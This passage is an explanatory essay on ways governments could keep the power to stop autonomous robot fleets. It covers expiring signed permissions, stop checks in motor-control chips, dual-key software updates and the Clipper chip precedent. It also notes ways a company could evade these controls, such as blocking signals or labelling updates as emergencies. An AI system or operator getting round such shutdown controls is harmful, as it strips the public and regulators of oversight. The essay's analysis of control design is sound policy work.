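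A company could also remove the receiver or block its signal, and if robots did this work, it wouldn't need mechanics who might object. Governments could respond by requiring each car to renew its permission to drive regularly. Suppose a signed permission lasts 24 hours and cars collect a new one every hour. If officials stopped issuing them, the whole fleet would stop within a day, even if the company blocked the signal. Engineers would have 23 hours to repair an accidental failure before any car stopped. Shorter permissions would stop a fleet sooner but make a breakdown like the one in Wuhan more likely.

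The best place for such a check is probably the motor-control chip, because chips are among the last things a robot company could make for itself. But this would give the chip's manufacturer great power over the fleet, a serious drawback if the manufacturer is in a hostile country.

An outside body could prevent secret changes to the stopping rules by holding a second key for software updates, so that cars would install only versions that both it and the company had signed. It would need engineers who understood the software, and it might delay an urgent safety fix. It could allow emergency updates first and review them afterwards, but a company that wanted to resist would then call its update an emergency.

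Giving the government a copy of the keys that command the fleet would be much more dangerous, because officials, or anyone who stole the keys, could send the cars wherever they liked. The United States tried something similar with telephones in 1993, when it promoted an encryption chip called Clipper and planned to split each chip's key between two government agencies. A year later the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the system by forging a check code that had only 65,536 possible values. The plan failed, partly because many people did not trust the government with the keys.

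A key that can only stop robots is safer than one that can also give them other commands, but hackers or an abusive government could still misuse it. For today's robotaxis, this risk may well outweigh the benefit, because police and utilities can already stop them at their depots. The case for a key would be stronger for a fleet that could repair itself and charge at dozens of unstaffed sites, and much stronger if the robots could overpower people. A regulator could therefore require the key only once a fleet reached a certain level of self-maintenance, and test that level by keeping all human workers out of the depots for a week.
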